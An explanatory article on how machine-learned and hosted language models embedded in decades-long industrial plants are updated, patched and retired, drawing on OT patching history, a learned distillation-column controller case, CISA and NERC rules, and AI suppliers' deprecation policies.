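# Updating and retiring AI models embedded in decades-long industrial deployments

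## Industrial control systems and the models built into them

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and production lines. Factories, power stations, refineries and water works keep it running for decades and seldom change its software. Suppliers now build machine-learned models into this equipment. An embedded model is one that an industrial product or control system depends on in service. The companies that make the newest kinds of model replace them every year or two, so a plant can outlast its models many times over. Its owner needs to know which model is running, notice when it goes wrong, correct or contain it, and eventually remove it.

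No plant has yet run one of the newer models for a full service life. Most conclusions about their later years are inferred from how plants have patched control software, how older data-driven models held up, and what AI suppliers do today when they withdraw a model.

### From sensors to business systems

Engineers commonly divide a plant's computing into levels, using a scheme called the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) includes a table of AI uses at each level. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries.

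| Level | Equipment | Uses of models that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors | Source of training data |
| 1 | Controllers: industrial computers that read sensors and drive equipment in a fixed cycle, commonly programmable logic controllers (PLCs) | Small pre-trained models for spotting anomalies, balancing loads and holding a known safe state |
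| 2 | Supervisory systems for one process or line, with the operators' screens | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian, a database of past measurements | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and company networks | Language models and AI agents for office workflows; joint analysis of plant and business data |

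Predictive models are typical up to Level 3, and language models are typical above it, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They also advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

The levels run at very different speeds. *Embedding the MLOps Lifecycle into OT Reference Models* (Schindler, Binder and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related scheme in which Level 4 works in months and Level 0 in seconds or milliseconds. A model at the bottom has to produce its output within the controller's cycle, on modest hardware. Siemens sells a module for this purpose that runs neural networks and plugs directly into a PLC, according to the exhibit listings of the industrial trade fair Hannover Messe. Models at higher levels have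 more time and computing power. One example is a soft sensor, which uses easily measured temperatures, pressures and flows to estimate a quantity that is too slow or expensive to measure directly, such as product purity.

### How long the parts last

A chemical plant typically lasts 30 years and a steel or cement plant 40, according to *Lifespan of infrastructure, transportation, and buildings*, a page on the blog Energy Skeptic that reproduces what appears to be a 2020 text by the International Energy Agency (IEA). These figures are roughly consistent with the IEA's own commentary, in which analysts write that many heavy industrial plants still run more than 40 years after construction, though most go through major maintenance and upgrades in that time.

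The control equipment inside is replaced sooner. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, OT components last 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for ordinary IT. The dates below for particular products are published ones. Those for two PLC families come from Automation Trader's *The end of an era* (2025) and Siemens' *SIMATIC S7-1200*, and those for industrial PCs come from Siemens (2025). Microsoft's dates cover the long-term Windows versions used in fixed-function equipment, and NVIDIA's *Jetson Product Lifecycle* covers Jetson modules, small computers that run AI models inside machines.

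| Part | Published dates | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens S7-300 controller | Production ended October 2025, after more than two decades of service; spare parts until about 2033 | Automation Trader |
| Siemens S7-1200 controller, first generation | New units until October 2027; spare parts until about 2036 | Siemens |
| Siemens industrial PCs | Spare parts for five years after the phase-out notice; three or two years for some ranges | Siemens |
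| Windows 10 IoT Enterprise LTSC 2021 | Support until January 2032 | Microsoft |
| Windows 11 IoT Enterprise LTSC 2024 | Support until October 2034 | Microsoft |
| Jetson AGX Orin Industrial | Available through July 2033 | NVIDIA |
| Jetson T5000 | Available through August 2035 | NVIDIA |

A chemical plant that starts up in 2027 and runs for 30 years will close in 2057, two decades after the latest date in the table. The PCs are a particular concern because a learned model is more likely to run on one of them than in the PLC, and their spare parts run out much sooner after a phase-out notice.

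Published dates can also change. NVIDIA's list showed the industrial version of an older module, the AGX Xavier, as available through July 2031. In spring 2026, Connect Tech, a Canadian supplier of Jetson-based systems, notified its customers in *PCN #: CTIU-00115 / CTIU-00116* that NVIDIA was bringing forward the end of life of its Xavier and TX2 modules because their memory chips had become scarce and expensive. CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026) gives 1 July 2026 for final orders and 15 July 2027 for last shipments, four years earlier than NVIDIA's list. Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia accelerates end-of-life for some Jetson AI processors due to memory shortages* that these dates are Connect Tech's, though Connect Tech describes them as based on NVIDIA's own. NVIDIA commits to only eight months' notice before the last shipment.

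Software support for the same modules was due to end even sooner. NVIDIA announced in its *JetPack 5 upcoming End-of-Life notice* that it would end support for JetPack 5, the software that Xavier modules run on, in the third quarter of 2026. A developer replied on NVIDIA's forum that the company had promised Xavier devices until 2028 in its lifecycle list. Owners can keep using JetPack 5 without fixes from NVIDIA, or turn to RidgeRun, a partner firm that is preparing extended support on a Linux kernel with maintenance through 2031.

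### Who makes the model and who runs it

A language model usually reaches a plant through several companies. A developer trains a general model, called the base model. An equipment vendor turns it into a product, such as an assistant that answers questions about a turbine. An integrator connects the product to the plant's data and control system, and the plant owner operates it. The model is local if its files are stored on equipment in the plant, and hosted if they stay on a supplier's servers and the plant reaches them over a network. The supplier can change or withdraw a hosted model without anyone visiting the site.

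The owner is at the end of this chain and often has a contract only with the company directly before it. CISA and its co-authors therefore want owners to settle in advance what the AI manufacturer, the OT supplier and the integrator are each responsible for. They note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. They advise owners to demand a software bill of materials (a list of the components in a product), ask where the models are hosted, and keep the ability to switch AI features off.

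Models that predict or control a single process often have a shorter chain, with no base model. The Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa sells one such model, a learned controller. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, describes how the controller is built and delivered. The customer sends Yokogawa two years of historical process data. Yokogawa's software uses the data to build a simulator of the process, then trains the control model in it. The finished model goes to the site with a report and runs on a dedicated station between Levels 2 and 3, which exchanges data with the plant's control system.

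An owner who holds the model file can still depend on the vendor. For the version that runs on small industrial computers, Yokogawa (2023) requires access to its learning service, a software package and a licence to run the models. Dependence on one vendor is not new in OT. NIST notes that support sometimes comes from only one vendor, and that an owner who installs third-party software without that vendor's approval can lose that support.

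### Why no single line can be corrected

When an ordinary control program malfunctions, an engineer can look for the faulty instruction. If a pump starts at the wrong tank level, for example, a line of code is comparing the level with the wrong number. In a well-built program, correcting that line changes little besides when the pump starts.

A learned model also comes with code, and that code can have ordinary bugs. But the code mostly carries out arithmetic. What comes out for a given input depends on the weights, the numbers that training has set. Take about the simplest soft sensor possible, which estimates impurity *y* from temperature *T* and pressure *P*:

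*y* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*T* + *w*₂*P*

Training picks the three weights that give the smallest total error over a set of past laboratory results. If the estimates are too low only when the process runs hot, an engineer can raise *w*₁ by an amount *d*, but this adds *d* × *T* to every estimate, including those that were right before. Lowering *w*₀ to compensate makes the estimates at low temperatures too low. A neural network has thousands or billions of weights and can fit curves that this linear formula cannot, so retraining may come much closer to correcting only the wrong estimates. Its weights are still shared among many outputs, and nobody can tell from them which other outputs will change, so the corrected model has to be tested as a new model.

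A behavioural fault is a wrong or dangerous way of acting that comes from what a model has learned. CISA and its co-authors list the difficulty of understanding a model's decisions among the risks in operational technology (OT), because it makes errors hard to diagnose and lengthens recovery. With language models, a fault may also not reappear when someone tries to reproduce it, because engineers usually build some randomness into the output and the same question can get a different answer.

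A model can also become less accurate while its file stays the same. This happens through drift, a change in the inputs or in how they relate to the right answer, and an altered production process is enough to cause it. Software companies respond by continuously retraining and redeploying models, a practice they call MLOps. Schindler and colleagues see a basic conflict between MLOps and OT, whose designers aim for stability and predictable timing. Rolling updates suit a web service better than a process that runs around the clock, and a plant has few opportunities to test a model in production.

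### A learned controller in a chemical plant

The best-documented case of a learned model in direct control of a process is in Yokkaichi, Japan, where a distillation column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to JSR Corporation when the project began in August 2020 and passed to ENEOS Materials in April 2022. Conventional automatic control had never managed two of the column's valves. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

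Yokogawa's controller was trained on a simulator of the plant by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. Yokogawa (2022) describes the steps that followed. Engineers compared the model's behaviour with past operating data and then with live data, and checked, among other things, whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. For six months, operators reviewed the model's settings and entered the ones they accepted by hand. The model controlled the valves directly only after this, within rule-based limits and with the plant's existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown still active. An ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier."

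The model ran the column for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or off-specification product. Operators were uneasy at first. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall phone calls during the run asking whether it was all right to stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways nobody had thought of. The trial resumed after a scheduled maintenance shutdown. ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023, by which time Yokogawa (2023) reported that it had operated for nearly a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C, and used 40% less steam than manual control. In 2026 ENEOS reported that the system had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and without model-related problems.

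Accounts differ on what happened to the model at the 2022 shutdown. In their March 2023 announcement, the companies said the same model "could remain in use" after modifications to the plant, and Donepudi and colleagues write that it resumed without retraining. But in its later account of the project, Yokogawa describes a new version, "with even higher stability", that started in April 2022. Yokogawa's engineers had modified it using ENEOS's data on how the first version behaved. Both can be true if the old model would still have worked and the engineers chose to improve it anyway. If the later account is right, the 40% saving was achieved mostly with the second version, and the case is weaker evidence than the announcement suggests that a model can keep working unchanged after a plant is modified. Plant staff have since worked on another version, meant to hold the level within about 2% of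 target, compared with 5% for the current one. They told Yokogawa they will go back to the current model if the new one fails.

All of these figures come from the vendor, its customer, or coverage the vendor sponsored, but the length of the run is still hard to dismiss. The method has also spread. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several such models control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Initial results showed 10% to 15% less use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gas) and about 5% less use of electricity, though the detailed evaluation was still under way.

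### An example plant

From here on, the running example is an invented chemical plant with a 30-year life and a planned shutdown for maintenance every four years. The seven shutdowns fall in years 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28.

The plant has two embedded models. The first is a local soft sensor that estimates the product's impurity every minute. The laboratory tests a sample every 12 hours to check the sensor, so there are 720 estimates for each check. Between shutdowns, the sensor produces about 2.1 million estimates and the laboratory tests about 2,900 samples. The second is a hosted language model that advises the operators. It does not move valves, but operators may act on its advice. If its developer releases a new base model every year or two, 15 to 30 generations will appear before the plant closes.

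## How industrial control software has been patched

Suppose the example plant's soft sensor runs on a Windows PC near the control room. Long before anyone offers a new version of the model, the owner will have to decide whether and when to install updates to Windows and to the control software beside it. Many of these updates are patches, which fix security flaws. A new model version would have to go through similar tests and wait for the same shutdowns, so data on how industry handles patches gives a rough idea of how long the new version would take to reach the plant.

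### From disclosure to installation

The process starts when somebody finds a flaw and tells the vendor. The vendor or a government agency later publishes an advisory describing it. Publication can be slow even when attackers are already using the flaw. Dragos' *Launched* (2026), a summary of the industrial security firm's annual review, mentions several incidents in which Dragos told vendors about such flaws, then waited more than 90 days for public disclosure.

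Vendors of supervisory control (SCADA) systems seldom produce a patch as soon as they learn of a problem, because they must test it extensively before release. Pauna and Moulinos (2013) describe this delay in *Window of exposure… a real problem for SCADA systems?*, a paper for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. One of their examples is Stuxnet, malware that attacked industrial controllers. Experts identified it in June 2010, but the manufacturer did not release a patch for the weakness in its controllers until 2012.

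If the flaw is in Windows, Microsoft writes the patch and the control-system vendor then checks whether its own products still work with it. An owner who patches without the vendor's agreement can lose the warranty.

The vendor tests the patch on a typical reference system, but the plant may have other software and equipment connected. Pauna and Moulinos therefore want owners to run their own tests on a copy of the system or on spare machines. This can take days or weeks. The delay is risky because many people now have the patch, and an attacker who obtains it can work out what the flaw was.

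After the tests, the patch often has to wait for the plant to stop. *ICSPatch* (Rajput, Doumanidis and Maniatakos, 2023) points out that conventional patching restarts the device to load the new code, and a controller in the middle of a process cannot simply restart. The paper presents a way to patch a controller's memory while it runs. Some plants can avoid the wait because they have two machines for the same job. The German energy association's guidance, which Pauna and Moulinos summarise, is to patch the standby machine, switch over to it, test it, and only then patch the other.

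Before installing a patch, the owner needs a backup and a plan for rolling back to the previous version if the new one causes trouble. Rollback mostly takes preparation on a PC, but it can be difficult on controllers in the field because some have limited memory and slow communication lines.

Some owners go through this process and decide against the patch. They may judge that a change in a component's behaviour is a bigger risk than the flaw, or the device may lack the capacity to run the patched software. In other cases, no patch is available because the vendor has stopped supporting the product or gone out of business.

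### The window of exposure

Pauna and Moulinos define the window of exposure in two ways. For a product, it runs from the disclosure of a flaw until a patch is available. For an owner, it ends only when every affected system has the patch. The owner's version is the more useful one here, and it has three main parts:

*window* = *time to get a fix* + *time to test it* + *wait for a chance to install it*

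Vendors told ENISA that industrial customers install patches every six months to a year, and that more frequent patching is often too expensive. The example plant stops fully only every four years. If fixing and testing take six months together and patches become ready at random times, a patch that can be installed only during a shutdown then waits two years on average. The average window is therefore two and a half years, and the maximum is four and a half. If the vendor and the owner cut fixing and testing to one month, the average falls only to 25 months. If the plant instead finds a safe way to install patches once a year, the average falls to 12 months, even if fixing and testing still take six. A patch that needs a shutdown is never installed if it becomes ready after the last one, in year 28.

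These calculations are for an invented plant and do not apply to patches that can go onto a standby machine. They suggest that in a plant with long runs, adding a second machine or agreeing on a yearly stop for the PC may shorten the window more than a faster vendor would.

### What has been measured

The two oldest figures are the weakest, because Pauna and Moulinos report them second-hand and give no method for either. They quote an official at ICS-CERT, then the US government's response team for control systems, who said that 60% of the patches it saw in 2011 failed to fix the reported flaw. That figure does not measure how often patches disrupted plants. The paper also quotes a January 2012 conference talk, according to which fewer than half of the 364 public flaws in ICS-CERT's records had a patch.

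In *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2017) followed more than 100,000 industrial devices reachable from the internet and found that fewer than 30% moved to a patched version within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure. Their sample leaves out equipment behind firewalls, where careful owners keep controllers, and it is hard to say which way this tilts the result. Owners who leave a controller open to the internet may also be careless about patches, but their devices may be easier to update remotely. Counting upgrades also misses owners who made the flaw harmless another way, such as by switching off the function that contained it.

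*The Global State of Security in Industrial Control Systems* (2021) found at least one known flaw in most of the internet-connected operational technology (OT) devices it scanned. The study concludes that either the devices' owners neglect security in general or patching is too hard to be feasible.

More recent figures come from Dragos, a company that sells industrial security products. Dragos (2026) reported in a February press release that 26% of the previous year's advisories offered neither a patch nor any other mitigation, and that 2% of industrial flaws needed immediate action. Its blog post about the same review puts these figures at 25% and 3%, and adds that 71% of flaws could wait for the next maintenance period or be handled with other protective measures, while 27% did not justify any work. Attackers were actively using 4% of the flaws. Dragos also judged a quarter of the official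 severity scores to be wrong, which matters to owners who use those scores to choose what to patch first.

The security vendor TXOne surveyed 150 senior executives in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia for its 2024 report. According to SecurityWeek's *Organizations Still Not Patching OT Due to Disruption Concerns*, 85% of their organisations did not patch regularly, and most installed patches quarterly or less often. The executives' reasons included a lack of staff or expertise (48%), fear of disruption (47%), and missing vendor support or patch testing (43%). Nearly 60% used planned downtime for patching, and 55% tested patches in a controlled environment first. Executives may not know what their engineers do on site, but their answers suggest that a shorter wait for shutdowns would solve only part of the problem, because patches also need staff to test them.

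### A shared component: URGENT/11

In July 2019 the security firm Armis disclosed 11 flaws, which it called URGENT/11, in the network software IPnet. IPnet was part of VxWorks, an operating system used in many controllers, medical devices and printers. Wind River, the company behind VxWorks, had patches ready, but each equipment maker had to build them into its own software, test the result and offer it to customers, who then started on the steps described above.

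The flaws were also present in products that did not use VxWorks, because IPnet's original developer, the Swedish firm Interpeak, had licensed the software to other operating-system makers before Wind River bought the company in 2006. Owners of those products had no reason to think a VxWorks advisory concerned them. In December 2020, nearly a year and a half after the disclosure, Armis reported that 97% of the affected industrial devices were still unpatched.

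A base model can end up in many products in the same way. If several vendors build assistants on one base model, a behavioural fault in the model may appear in all of them, perhaps in slightly different forms, and each vendor will have to correct and test its own version. An owner who does not know which base model an assistant uses will not know that a warning about that model applies to it.

### An unsupported system: Windows XP and WannaCry

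Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows XP in April 2014. A few months earlier, Pauna and Moulinos had warned that flaws found after that date would get no patches. They also warned that owners of old control systems often follow the rule "if it isn't broken, don't fix it". Many plants kept using XP after support ended.

In May 2017 WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself between Windows computers, stopped production at Renault factories and disrupted hospitals and companies around the world. It used a flaw that Microsoft had patched in March. Windows XP users needed a paid support contract to get that patch before the outbreak. Microsoft released it to all of them within about a day of the outbreak.

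Most WannaCry victims had a patch available and had not installed it. The security company Kaspersky Lab counted about 98% of infections on Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. Researchers who tried the worm on Windows XP, which was no longer supported, found that it tended to crash the machine before it could spread. Unsupported systems are dangerous, but WannaCry is not very good evidence of this, even though it is the lesson usually drawn from the attack.

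*Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2021) attributes the spread of WannaCry, and of the destructive NotPetya attack a month later, to organisations neglecting their updates. That seems fair for an office network, but a plant that installed patches every six to twelve months, as ENISA's vendors described, could have been on schedule and still vulnerable to WannaCry two months after the patch came out.

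### The American grid rule

Most industrial owners decide for themselves how quickly to look at a patch, but electricity companies in North America have deadlines under *CIP-007-6*, a mandatory standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). *Security Patch Management* (2026), a presentation from Texas RE, which oversees compliance in Texas, explains these deadlines. At least every 35 days, a company must check which newly released security patches apply to its systems. Within another 35 days, it must install each applicable patch, write a dated mitigation plan, or revise an existing plan.

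A patch can therefore be about 70 days old before the company has to do more than assess it. Even then, the company can commit to a plan for dealing with the flaw instead of installing the patch. According to Texas RE, the plan must list the actions the company will take and a timeframe for completing them. The rule limits how long the company can take to decide, but it sets no fixed number of days for completing those actions, which gives a plant that cannot stop more time to act.

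ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018) notes that NERC's patching rule covers only flaws that come to a company's attention through the release of a patch. This gap matters more now than when NERC wrote the rule. Dragos found that a quarter of advisories come with no fix, and the rule does not require a plan for those flaws. A critic on Energy Central objects that a company must act on every applicable patch, even one that removes little or no risk, which takes time away from more dangerous flaws outside the rule. Both objections seem right to the extent that the rule bases a company's obligations on the release of patches when it should base them on risk.

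Some evidence suggests that regulation helps anyway. *The SANS 2025 State of ICS Security Report* (Christopher, 2025), which surveyed more than 330 industrial security professionals, found that regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly half the financial and safety impact. This difference cannot be attributed to patch deadlines alone, because the regulations also cover access, logging and audits, and Christopher notes that larger organisations with mandates tend to have more mature security programs.

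### AI-found flaws and the three-day deadline

By 2026 AI was helping both researchers and attackers find flaws. In a blog post about a new order to US agencies, reported in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, CISA officials wrote that AI was "vastly increasing the pace" of discovery. Organisations were already falling behind. The officials cited Verizon figures showing that in 2025 organisations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers are known to have used, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. These figures are for organisations in general, not for plants.

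The order, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), dates from 10 June. It sets the urgency of a fix by four questions:

1. Can the public reach the affected device?
2. Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of flaws known to have been used in attacks?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Would the attacker gain total control of the device, or only partial control?

If a flaw scores worst on all four, the agency must fix it within three days and must also check whether someone has already broken in. According to Nozomi Networks (2026), a vendor of industrial monitoring systems, other dangerous combinations also have a three-day limit. Less urgent flaws get 14 or 60 days, and the rest can wait until the next upgrade. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to put the timelines into practice.

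The three-day limit has attracted most of the attention, but when CISA analysed one large agency, only 1% of its flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, still expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them.

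The directive binds federal civilian agencies, so most plants have no legal duty to follow it. It covers industrial equipment only as part of an agency's information systems, such as the heating and power systems of a government building. Ampyx Cyber's *Would a CISA OT Directive Regulate Utilities?* notes that such directives cannot bind private or municipal utilities, water systems, pipelines or chemical plants. They are hard to enforce even within government. After an earlier directive on cloud services, 88 of 102 agencies missed the deadline for at least some of the mandatory settings, and the department's inspector general found that CISA had no power to compel them.

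CISA recommends the approach to everyone else, and requirements like these can end up in contracts. The law firm Wiley warns in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that people may mistake the deadlines for a schedule that all organisations should follow. It also notes that CISA's guidance does not address flaws without a patch. The grid rule has the same gap. The example plant could hardly comply, because it shuts down only once every four years. The chance that a shutdown begins within three days of a given disclosure is about 0.2%.

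In October, an industry group called the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition asked CISA for a separate directive on industrial equipment in federal agencies. Starks (2026) reports in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* that the coalition acknowledged BOD 26-04 already contains some requirements for such equipment, but wanted an order devoted to it, with a named official responsible at each agency. One difficulty is that CISA doesn't have a full picture of what the agencies own, and an owner can't patch a controller in three days if it doesn't know the controller is there.

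On 30 November CISA published an alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), about attack tools in which language models carry out stages of a break-in by themselves. CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving these tools, including some at critical infrastructure organisations. It says the tools let attackers work faster and against more targets, but do not change their methods or the flaws they go after. It advises patching the riskiest flaws promptly and, where that is not feasible, removing the device or putting other protection around it.

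### Whether most flaws can still wait

Many people who secure plants think that most industrial flaws do not need a quick patch. Parsons, in *Risk-Based Vulnerability Management and Patching Industrial Systems*, writes that mature organisations have stopped trying to patch everything each month. The Dragos percentages support him, though only 27% of flaws needed no patch at all. The 71% in the middle still need either a patch at the next maintenance period or some protection in its place.

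The history of attacks also supports this. *Vulnerabilities and Attacks* classifies eight well-known pieces of malware and marks only two, Stuxnet and VPNFilter, as relying on existing unpatched flaws. In 2026, attackers hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that much of the affected equipment should not have been on the internet and had default passwords or none. Patching does little to protect equipment that has no password.

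Faster attackers leave owners less time to install a patch before the flaw it fixes is exploited. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) cites a Microsoft report on a group that used one of the new tools and in several cases had privileged access to cloud infrastructure within three hours of first contact. Those were business systems, and there is much less public evidence of attacks this fast on controllers. Owners also face a growing number of flaws. If AI doubles the number found and the urgent share stays at 3%, they will have twice as many emergencies with the same staff.

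The two sides are partly counting different things. Dragos starts from flaws relevant to industrial control systems, while *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (Huff, Gandu and Novák, 2025) starts from CISA's catalogue of about 1,390 flaws that attackers have used. Only two entries were explicitly in industrial control software, but an estimated 65% could plausibly be present in a plant, because plants also have Windows, browsers and network gateways. That estimate is rough because a language model sorted the products into categories. Only 13% of the catalogue's entries came with specific instructions for protecting a system without the patch. Huff and colleagues wrote 252 such measures for 198 of the flaws, most often a recommendation to separate parts of the network. They rated how well these should work but have not yet tested them on representative equipment.

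A controller on a closed network can therefore probably still wait for a shutdown to be patched. A two-year wait has become hard to defend for the PC beside it if outsiders can reach that PC, directly or through the business network, and the soft sensor may well be running there. Ampyx Cyber advises cutting the connection first, since exposure is the only one of CISA's four factors that an owner controls.

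None of this helps with a behavioural fault in the model itself. A security flaw can often wait because an attacker needs access, which the owner can block. But if the soft sensor underestimates impurity whenever the process runs hot, hot weather alone can trigger the error, and a firewall cannot prevent it. An owner therefore cannot use the Dragos percentages to estimate how many model faults are safe to leave until the next shutdown.

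## How AI suppliers retire models and services

The example plant's other model, which advises operators, runs on a supplier's servers, so a new version never has to wait for a shutdown. But the supplier decides when each version stops working, and it will retire many versions before the plant closes.

### What happens on the retirement date

Deprecation is the announcement that a supplier will withdraw a model, and retirement is the day the model stops being available. OpenAI puts each of its models in one of three states. An active model has no announced retirement. A deprecated model still works but has a shutdown date. After that date, the model enters the third state and no longer accepts requests through the standard API, the interface that other software uses to reach it.

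Other suppliers use similar words differently. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a "legacy" model gets no more updates and may be deprecated later. AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers Amazon Bedrock, a platform that offers models from many developers, uses "legacy" for a model that already has an end date. On Microsoft's Azure platform, a model in the "deprecated" stage still works, but in the data that software can query, the value "Deprecated" means the model no longer works. A script that watches for that value would alert an engineer only on the day the assistant stopped working.

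From a model's retirement date, Anthropic's API returns error 404 ("not found") to requests for that model. Google Cloud typically returns the same error, and Azure returns 410 ("gone"). The plant's operators would get no advice, and what they saw on their screens would depend on how the vendor wrote the assistant.

Azure can also switch customers to another model automatically. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1. Requests kept working, but the answers came from a model the customer might never have tested. Customers can turn off automatic switching, but their deployment then stops working when the model is retired. Stopping is probably safer for an assistant whose advice operators act on, because they are more likely to notice missing advice than changed advice.

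Switching to a newer model sometimes requires more than changing the model's name in the software. Anthropic's newer models reject requests that change the "temperature", a setting for how random the output is. OpenAI closed an entire interface, the Assistants API, in August 2026 after a year's notice.

### How much notice customers get

Databricks, a data platform that also hosts models, has some of the shortest notice periods. The table compares the main policies.

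| Supplier | Ordinary models | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months | Three months for specialised variants and image models; as little as two weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Dates on partner-run platforms can differ |
| Microsoft Azure | Date fixed at launch, usually 18 months ahead; reminder at least 60 days before | 30 days for previews; no extensions |
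| AWS Bedrock, models launched since 7 September 2026 | Six months for most | 45 days for some |
| Google Cloud | Date usually set at release | New access ends one month before retirement |
| Databricks | 30 or 90 days | Only recent users keep access in the meantime |

OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve the right to withdraw a model faster for safety or compliance reasons. Google generally sets a retirement date when it releases a model, according to Google Cloud's definitions of its lifecycle stages, but Gemini 3.5 Flash had none when it came out in May 2026. Google can also move a date, as it did for three Gemini 2.5 models, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*.

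Suppliers can change their retirement policies while a customer is using a model. A version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* from about autumn 2024 promised six months' notice and listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet as active. When Anthropic deprecated that model in August 2025, it gave customers 76 days' notice.

Suppliers also sometimes give less notice than their current policy requires. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. Both are generally available models, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that the six-month minimum already applied in August. OpenAI published no reason with the dates and did not invoke its safety exception. One possible explanation is that it is closing its fine-tuning service, which trains models further on customers' own examples. New fine-tuning ends eight days before the two models shut down,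 and a user's list in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, suggests that versions of them were the last models customers could still fine-tune. However, OpenAI also gave only about three months' notice for several text-to-speech models that October, so fine-tuning may not be the reason.

AWS's documentation has a similar discrepancy. *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* promises at least six months between legacy status and the end date for models launched on Bedrock before September 2026. But it also lists several Claude models that became legacy on 10 October and ended on 13 November in regions including Mumbai and London.

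Suppliers send retirement notices to the account holder, which in a plant is often the equipment vendor. OpenAI and Anthropic email customers who are using the model, but Anthropic tells customers who reach Claude through a cloud platform to check the dates themselves. If the vendor needs three months to adapt and test its assistant, the plant owner has three months left under OpenAI's six-month notice, while Anthropic's 60-day notice would run out before the vendor finished.

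The vendor may also not know which replacement model to test. Microsoft names the official replacement only about 90 to 120 days before retirement, because a model it chose earlier might no longer be the best one available. In August 2026 OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to users of GPT-5, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A vendor that had started testing in August would have had to choose between finishing its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and starting again with GPT-6.1 Sol.

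Returning to an old model is also harder during the notice period. On Bedrock, customers may lose access to a legacy model after 15 days without using it. A plant that switched early and kept the old model as a backup could be unable to use it if the new one failed in the third week. Sending the old model a few test questions every week would probably prevent this.

### Twelve to 22 replacements

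The full name of each model in the table below includes a version date. Counting from that date to retirement gives these approximate lifetimes:

| Model | Version date | Retirement | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
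| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |

The example plant runs for 30 years, or 360 months. If it adopts each model on its version date and uses it until the last day, the number of models it gets through is:

*models* = 360 / *lifetime in months*

If a plant runs for 30 years and each model lasts 16 to 29 months, the owner faces about 12 to 22 forced replacements, not counting the first model. If each model lasted only 12 months, there would be 29.

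These figures are optimistic because they leave out the time it takes to approve a model for use in a chemical plant. If approval takes six months, the useful lifetimes fall to between 10 and 23 months, and the number of replacements rises to between 15 and 35. Lifetimes could also change a great deal over 30 years, and the figures are extrapolated from only a few years of retirements of similar models.

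Planned shutdowns are four years apart, and any model in the table that the plant adopts at one shutdown will retire at least 19 months before the next. The plant does not have to stop to switch a hosted model, but the owner may want to try the new one during a shutdown. The chance that a planned shutdown begins during the notice period is 12.5% if the notice is six months and about 4% if it is 60 days.

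Buying the same model from another platform can change its retirement date by a few months. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, but Bedrock will offer it until April 2027. By contrast, Microsoft scheduled GPT-4.1's retirement on Azure for three months before OpenAI's own date. The owner needs the exact version name to look up these dates. Lu (2026), in *Clarification on OAI Model Expiration Date*, asked Microsoft why GPT-5 seemed to have two Azure retirement dates ten months apart. The earlier one belonged to a different model, GPT-5-chat.

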